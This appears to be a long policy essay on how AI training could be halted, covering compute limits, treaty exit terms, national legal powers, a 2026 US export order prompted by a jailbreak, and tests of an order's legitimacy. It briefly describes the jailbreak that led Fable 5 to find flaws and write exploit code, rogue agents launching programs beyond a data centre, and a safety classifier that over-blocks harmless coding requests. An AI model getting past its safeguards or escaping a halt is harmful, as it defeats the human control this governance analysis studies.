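In a joint halt, a company may be tempted to continue in secret. Suppose the values in the payoff table are monthly and the halt is meant to last a year. A company that keeps its word gets 3 a month, or 36 in total. A company that cheats gets 5 a month until its rival notices and restarts, and 1 a month after that. If the rival takes six months to notice, cheating also brings 36, so inspectors must detect cheating in less than six months to make it unprofitable. They must detect it much sooner if a few months of secret work could produce a decisive lead.

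To detect cheating, inspectors need a measure that works for every company. OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. No comparable figures are available from other laboratories, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Inspectors would have to test each company's models on the same hidden text.

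They also need audited figures. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the run begin. The blogger still accepts that something was moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule could confirm both dates and remove most of the doubt.

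Neither check would reveal a training run that a company had hidden altogether. To catch hidden runs, inspectors have to know where the large training runs are. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that would limit access to compute, the processing power used to train models. One of them works for the campaign group PauseAI.

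They prefer a compute threshold to capability tests because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Compute is also easy to quantify, and a limit on it applies before the dangerous model exists. Proposals often cite two figures:

- 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. FLOP here means the total number of calculations.
- 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of chips. FLOPS means calculations per second, so this limits how fast the cluster can work.

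At full speed, a cluster at the second limit would reach the first in about 28 hours. Inspectors who visited once a month could miss the whole run, so they would need continuous records from the chips.

A fixed limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years to have the same effect. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. The panel could lower it whenever a model matched the previous best results on a broad set of tests with less compute.

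A joint halt could set limits on both compute and perplexity, and stop a company at whichever it reached first. A compute limit can count reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure, and perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods that use no extra compute.

The pause button would combine several controls. Chips could be designed not to exceed a set amount of computation or run without a licence. A global register would track chips from the factory to the buyer, and sellers would have to verify their customers' identities. Governments would restrict exports and could cap production. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation, where a tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards.

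They admit that not all of this is ready, especially the changes to hardware. A halt among a few American companies could begin with simpler checks, such as having evaluators compare each company's chip use with the jobs it has declared. A halt that included China would need a register of chips or something equally hard to evade, because each government would suspect the other of hiding a data centre.

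### How far agreement had got by December 2026

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came from employees, who could not bind their companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counted 1,134 signatories in July. They acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government for help, in effect asking it to change the companies' incentives.

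On 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Two other chief executives, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei that day.

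In Holland & Knight's example of a rule this might lead to, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer went any further. But nobody adopted such a rule in September. The firmest commitments, from Anthropic and OpenAI, concerned embedded evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That incentive is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, as it did at Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware reports that China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that settles its rules before saying who is invited.

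In its post of 30 November, OpenAI proposed that its capability limits, and the safeguards needed to pass them, become standards shared between laboratories. It argued that this would protect careful companies from falling behind. It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

Constantin notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. InfoCom adds that OpenAI left the role of governments open. OpenAI also could have named a limit that it would observe if, say, Anthropic and Google did the same, but the proposal makes no such conditional promise.

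There may be little time to fill these gaps. OpenAI's Pachocki expects that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and that these advances could outpace progress in monitoring, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI said they meant to pace this work rather than stop it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to Amodei's plan.

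Releases are weak evidence about training, because a company that released a model in October may have trained it before anyone called for a slowdown. But the pattern fits the lower right corner of the table, with every company still working and two of them accepting some delay on their own.

### Ending a joint halt

Companies and states are more likely to join a halt if they know how it could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the compute used in training. They would raise the cap in steps as they met certain conditions. He assumes the signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

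Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most dealt only with a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its goal.

He judges possible conditions by four criteria. A good condition should accurately reflect whether the danger has fallen, even when companies are trying to meet it by any means available. It should leave states enough sovereignty that they aren't driven to cheat. Everyone should be able to verify when someone has met it, and it should have worked in past agreements. Finke ranks the criteria in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect great economic benefits from it.

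| Condition for relaxing the limit | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Easy to verify | It may outlast the danger, and it gives states little freedom |
| A fixed end date, with a vote on extension | Easy to verify, with good precedent | Developers can prepare to surge ahead when it ends |
| A state may withdraw after extraordinary events | Protects sovereignty | Others may reject its reasons, as the UN did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty |
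| An expert council finds the risk low enough | Addresses the danger itself | Governments may disagree with the council |

A council could estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the dangers differently. Finke's alternative is to give the council a list of specific problems to judge, like the unsolved mathematics problems that carry prizes. This would be easier to verify, but less accurate if researchers solved every listed problem and the danger came from something else.

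He recommends that signatories give four months' notice before withdrawing. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once could resume before the outsider was ready. The notice period would have to be shorter if construction became faster.

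Finke's overall recommendation combines several of these conditions. The limit would hold for a fixed period. The signatories would set up a new organisation at the start, and by the end of the period it would specify what must be true before AI development can safely continue. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

This is sensible, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, and the organisation would have time to find out. But the signatories would be accepting conditions they had not seen, and companies would lobby hard to make them easy to meet. The agreement should also keep the limit in place if the organisation misses its deadline. Otherwise, a state could end the halt by obstructing the organisation's work.

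A joint halt among companies also needs a notice period, because otherwise one false rumour could end the halt for everybody within hours. Four months would be too long where rivals are only a few months apart. A company that believed a rival had secretly restarted could instead give 30 days' public notice before restarting its own research, and evaluators could use that time to inspect the rival's chips.

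## What governments can order, and the US order of June 2026

A government can stop every developer in its territory at once, but only if a law covers the work it wants to stop. Suppose Heron, still in training, suddenly answers 45 of the 100 virus questions, and its makers ignore their own rule and keep training it. Officials in the European Union, China, Britain and the United States would find it easier to block Heron's release than to stop its training.

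### Existing powers

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit power. The European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models, which are strictest for models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

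Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so the Commission has no evident power to stop Heron's training. Its power over internal deployment is unclear, because the Act's preamble generally excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes but also provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

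China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services make a similar distinction. Regulators can order a provider to correct a violation and, in serious cases, to suspend the service. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Chinese officials may well have informal ways to stop a laboratory, but outsiders can't assess them because they have no published terms.

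Britain has no statute on frontier models, and AISI tests them only with the developers' agreement. However, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations prohibiting specified activities if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the need is urgent and existing law is not enough. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Such regulations could in principle prohibit a training run in Britain, but ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

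American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek fines, but no state official can order a company to stop training. New York's legislature went further in 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version later agreed with the governor dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

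The US federal government can restrict exports, and it can use emergency economic powers against foreign threats. Both powers apply only when a foreign person or country is involved. If American engineers train Heron in Ohio and no foreigner has access to it, neither power clearly applies.

| Legal power | Training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Excluded before release | Unclear | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
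| China's 2023 measures | Excluded if there is no public service | Excluded | Regulators can suspend a service |
| UK emergency regulations | Possible in theory | Possible in theory | Possible in theory |
| California's SB 53 | Fines for breaking published promises | Risk summaries, with fines | Fines, but no order to stop |
| US export controls | Foreign staff only | Foreign staff only | Foreign users, if access counts as an export |
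| US emergency economic powers | Only dealings with foreigners | Only dealings with foreigners | Foreign users, with an exception for informational materials |

Most of these powers therefore apply when a model is released, because lawmakers designed them when most of the danger seemed to come from customers. They are poorly suited to a model that breaks out of a test or helps build its successor before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

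### Halting research by withholding money

The US government has halted research by pausing funding, without banning the work. In summer 2014, federal laboratories disclosed several accidents with dangerous organisms, including the possible exposure of staff to anthrax. On 17 October, the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the airways.

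Researchers could still study naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to make those viruses more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently needed to protect public health or national security. The White House asked scientists who already had federal money for the riskier work to stop voluntarily. The NIH stopped 21 projects at first and later allowed 10 of them to continue.

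One project that the NIH judged to be outside the pause had to follow a precise halting rule. The non-profit EcoHealth Alliance was funding work that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH told it to stop, and to report the data, if a combined virus grew more than ten times as much as the original strain. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report a later experiment in which infected mice became sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. In either case, the NIH depended on EcoHealth, whose work it would have stopped, to report that the halting condition had been met.

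The pause lasted three years and two months. An advisory board studied the risks and benefits, and in January 2017 the White House described the kind of review an agency would have to adopt before resuming funding. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one on 19 December 2017, and the NIH lifted the pause the same day. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the likely benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. As at Asilomar, the work restarted because a safeguard was ready, even though scientists still disagreed about the danger.

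An agency can pause funding quickly because it needs no new law to stop giving out its own money. But the pause does not bind anyone with other sources of funds, and frontier AI companies have plenty. The US government is only a customer of theirs. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the label barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept developing and releasing models. When the government wanted to restrict two of them in June, it used export law.

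### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to give the government voluntary access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

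The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports Sacks's view that the jailbreak was serious and that the government acted reluctantly, as a last resort.

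At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, but not permanent residents. According to Spencer Fane, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

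The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available, and the order did not stop it from training new ones. But the department did restrict some internal use by barring foreign employees from using the two models.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day. The company said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to the whole industry would essentially halt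 new releases, because nobody can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

### Whether access is an export

The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the department can also tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will benefit.

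Officials call such a notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, and the government doesn't normally publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never used one so broadly.

Export law covers technology that someone sends abroad or releases to a foreigner inside the country. The order therefore depended on treating access to a model as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2016 the department itself said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

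The department's past practice also weakens its case. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

The regulations exclude the version of a program that runs on a computer from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat an AI model's answers more strictly, though the department could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing.

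Rozenshtein suggests another argument the department could make. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as some software for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer might count as technology even if access to the model does not. This could justify blocking particular answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

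The order was also much broader than the danger it cited. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to people from every country. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

The department's case was strongest for controlling the model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without Anthropic. Rozenshtein points out that ordinary users never receive the weights. A control on the weights would mainly affect foreign researchers at Anthropic, possibly including some whom the company needed to fix the flaw. The government therefore had fairly secure authority under export law over these researchers, whom it had least reason to fear, but its authority over the outside users it was worried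 about was doubtful.

It also gives officials an indirect way to disrupt research. If a laboratory's foreign staff lost access to the weights, a training run might stop because too few people could work on it. That would be a poor way to halt dangerous work, because a company with enough American engineers could continue.

Emergency economic powers would not have been a better basis than export law. The government has used them to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia, but the statute forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, these powers are an even weaker basis than export law.

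### The evidence

The government has not published its analysis, so the strength of its evidence is hard to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had first raised the matter with the White House. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to.

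Anthropic did publish its finding that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

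If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model, and by the net-harm test, leaving Fable 5 available added almost no risk. Officials could reply that on 12 June they did not know whether the same trick would unlock something worse, and that a short stop to find out was worthwhile. That is a good argument for stopping for a few days. Anthropic had already claimed in its first statement that other models could do the same, and the government could have checked this quickly.

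The order also lacked two parts of a halting condition, because the government had published neither a trigger nor a criterion for resuming work. Anthropic did know which work had to stop, who had decided and what it had to do. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for both missing parts. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026) contains twelve questions, including what criteria would end the restriction, whether other models had the same capability, and whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before they issued the order.

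### How the order ended

Senior Anthropic executives, including co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. Fortune (2026) reports that officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns. This criterion for resumption left the government to decide what its concerns were and when Anthropic had addressed them.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's foreign staff use it again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back first because the government could choose who used it. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, 18 days after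 imposing it, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's main change was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests and blocks them. Anthropic says it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, especially in routine programming, and some customers complained that the model had become worse.

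The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had found inadequate. These judgements can be consistent, since a strong safeguard may still have a dangerous gap, but the department has not said what the gap was.

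In return for the withdrawal, Anthropic committed to finding and dealing with security risks, working with the government on standards for present and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. It gave more detail in its own announcement, promising to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research.

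The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the department set no criteria for reimposing it and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments remain secret, so outsiders will not be able to tell whether a future order is a response to a breach.

The effects reached other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. Refusing to join the voluntary scheme has therefore become risky, although the government still has not published a standard for which models it would block.

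Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure.

A government could use the scale as a trigger, for example by stopping access only when a jailbreak scores above an agreed level. But the first measure has the same weakness as the word "uniquely" in Meta's policy, so officials would need a fixed baseline like the one OpenAI uses in biology.

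### Amodei's five principles

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors found to pose unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that he also asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. By 30 November he wanted the power to reach further back, to training and internal use. Mynavi News summarises the five principles he proposed for companies at or near the frontier:

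1. Companies must assess the risks when they begin to train a new frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or a third party that it authorises, must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, training or internal use through a clear procedure.
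3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies must wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.
5. Models that reach set levels of capability must meet matching safety standards, or the authorities can block their training or deployment.

The second and fifth principles would fill most of the gap in existing law. If Heron answered 45 of the virus questions during training, the authorities could stop the run without waiting for a release or looking for a foreign user. The fifth is more predictable because a company would know the standard before it started the run, whereas under the second, officials would still have to decide what counts as unacceptable.

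A "clear procedure" also takes time. If a training run lasts 90 days and the hearings take 120, the model will exist before anyone can forbid it. To prevent this, Congress would have to let the agency suspend a run immediately for a short period, perhaps 14 days, while it gathers evidence and hears the company's reply.

The new rules would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Companies would remain liable under existing law for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every rule.

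Critics who want stronger controls doubt that regulators could use these powers well. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue, according to Common Dreams, that judging models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell what a model might do, and that companies would then carry on dangerously with official approval. This objection is weaker if developers must make a safety case before training, because uncertainty then counts against continuing.

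Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much effect. He does not see how the law could specify a risk report in a way that keeps a company such as xAI or Meta from gaming it. The leading laboratories already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a duty to test would change little unless somebody had to act on a bad result.

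Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. He is right that the waiting period is the only direct limit on speed. The power to block a run could also slow development, but only if officials were willing to use it.

By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the officials than about the models. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei has written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the people who would control the kill switch. He also expects that rules only rich laboratories can afford to follow will keep newcomers out. The rules would not apply to a start-up far behind the frontier, but one that caught up would suddenly have to pay for the audits, evaluators and lawyers that its larger rivals already had.

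The June order supports Le Pogam's first worry, since a single department acted on evidence it did not publish. It also shows the danger of having no specific law. Officials who believed they faced an emergency used the nearest statute available, which had no public criteria or appeal procedure.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but not with how Anthropic has lobbied. He says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws. That draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. Heron, unreleased and still in its makers' data centre, might never have met that test. Amodei has since promised to make passing his five principles into law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the bill the essay describes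 and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reports that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

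This is the most direct power to halt research in any of these proposals, because the ban would apply to development and no official would first have to find a particular model dangerous. Its scope would depend on the definition of superintelligence. A system would qualify if it matched or exceeded human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

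"Match" sets a much lower bar than most people mean by superintelligence. Officials might conclude that a model already on sale had passed it, depending on which people and tasks they chose for the comparison. The second part of the definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. The sponsors could make the ban easier to apply by letting the regulator set measurable limits that stop training well before a model meets either part of the definition.

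The temporary pause has a resumption criterion, but the president could greatly influence it because he would nominate the head of the cabinet-level agency that would write the rules. A president who opposed the pause could end it within weeks by appointing someone to write weak rules. If the Senate rejected his nominees, or Congress refused to fund the agency, the pause might continue for years even if the danger had fallen.

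The permanent ban sets no criterion for resuming work. Hunt's version of a moratorium would end once there was scientific consensus and public support, whereas Sanders and Casar would leave it to a future Congress to repeal the law. Supporters can defend this by arguing that a mistake might be irreversible. But a laboratory that discovered a safe method would have no procedure for showing it to anyone.

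Amodei's objections to a halt also apply to this bill, above all his objection that authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Its sponsors propose an international agreement in response, but American developers would have to stop before other countries had signed anything.

### Legislation in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these proposals. Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Sanders's office called it "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, though MeriTalk and others reported that Sanders introduced it that day. Amodei's principles are still an outline.

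Two narrower bills have sponsors from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the attack on Hugging Face (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026). It would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, order frontier laboratories to install the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. CyberScoop objects that rogue agents will not be so simple to deal with. A switch in the company's data centre may not stop an agent that has already started programs elsewhere, but it would have helped in September, when OpenAI's training run failed to stop automatically.

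The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a dispute over the act's effect on state laws. The first version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in those three areas. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force.

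This matters for halting because states may act before Congress does. If federal law overrode state law, a state might be unable to revive New York's ban on releasing dangerous models. President Trump has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Technology companies argue that one national standard would be cheaper to follow than fifty. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects even to a three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

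Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It also cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill, but the party has not agreed on which bill or which committee should write it.

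AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back and has encouraged "self-policing". If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every member voted and every Democrat were in favour, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Unless Trump changes his mind or that many Republicans break with him, a federal order to stop a training run before 2029 will probably have to rest on existing laws.

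## Recognising and obeying a legitimate instruction

Suppose Heron's makers get an email at 6 pm on a Friday, apparently from a minister, ordering them to stop training by 8 pm. They have two hours to decide whether the order is genuine, lawful and legitimate. It is genuine if the minister sent it. It is lawful if the law gives the minister this power and the minister used it properly. It is legitimate if the minister has a right to their obedience and not just the power to punish them.

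Whether an order is genuine, lawful and legitimate are separate questions. A rival could forge an emailed order. A dictator's order may be genuine, and lawful under the dictator's own laws, without giving anyone a moral reason to obey. An official who stops a dangerous run in an emergency might slightly exceed their legal powers and still deserve a few days' cooperation. A phone call can usually settle whether an order is genuine, but courts may need months to decide whether it is lawful. The company has to judge legitimacy for itself, so it should decide how to do so before any order arrives.

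### Four accounts of legitimacy

A company that promises to obey only legitimate instructions needs a stricter standard than whether people accept the government's authority, because people have accepted some very cruel governments. The sociologist Max Weber, describing how rulers obtain obedience, treated legitimacy as a matter of belief. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that people accept a ruler's right to command because of tradition, devotion to an exceptional person, or belief in the rules that define an office and its powers. Modern ministries rely mainly on the rules. By this account, an order to halt research is legitimate if people generally accept the authority behind it.

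In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. Heron's makers already have a reason not to help anyone start an epidemic. If a ministry has secret intelligence that terrorists are seeking that kind of help, Heron's makers will act on this reason better by obeying. An order can also help when the ministry knows no more than they do. In the earlier example of five companies, each added little risk, but together they made the world worse off. A government that stopped all five would give them an outcome they already had reason to want.

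Raz held that authority varies from person to person. He wrote that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. AI researchers may feel they are in the same position, but a pharmacologist choosing her own medicine mainly risks her own health, while AI developers would be judging risks to other people with a great deal of money at stake. Their expertise also does not let them stop their rivals.

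Democratic accounts of authority start from the fact that people disagree. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that a democratic vote publicly treats citizens as equals, so anyone who ignores the result is putting their own judgement above everyone else's. This gives a company a strong reason to obey a statute it thinks is mistaken. It applies less directly to a minister's order, which has democratic authority only if elected legislators gave the minister that power. Christiano also thinks a majority has no authority to abolish some citizens' basic liberties.

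David Estlund points out in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that tossing a coin is as fair as voting, yet nobody would want to be governed by coin toss. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because the process tends to do better than chance. Hearings and expert evidence therefore strengthen the authority of an order to halt. He also warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that whoever knows best has a right to rule. A laboratory may understand Heron better than any legislator and still have no right to decide how much danger the public should accept.

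There is no world electorate, so Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a separate standard for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). Such a body must have the continuing consent of democratic states. It must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and follow its own procedures and goals. It must release enough information for outsiders to check its work and challenge those goals. A body that halted AI research worldwide could provide a benefit that no single government can. It would be much less legitimate if it hid its evidence or let its strongest members continue training AI models.

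### A six-part test

Together, these accounts suggest six things a company can check without deciding whether it agrees with the order. Authority and procedure show whether the official is acting under rules that legislators made and people accept. If the order states its reasons and its scope closely fits the danger, that is evidence that obeying would serve reasons the company already has, as Raz requires. Equal treatment reflects Christiano's concern for equality, and a route to review lets outsiders correct mistakes. The last column applies these checks to the US order of June 2026.

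| Part | What to check | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | A law covers this work and this official | Doubtful, because it treated access to a model as an export |
| Proper procedure | The official took the required steps and gave notice if time allowed | Mixed: a signed letter, but about 90 minutes to comply |
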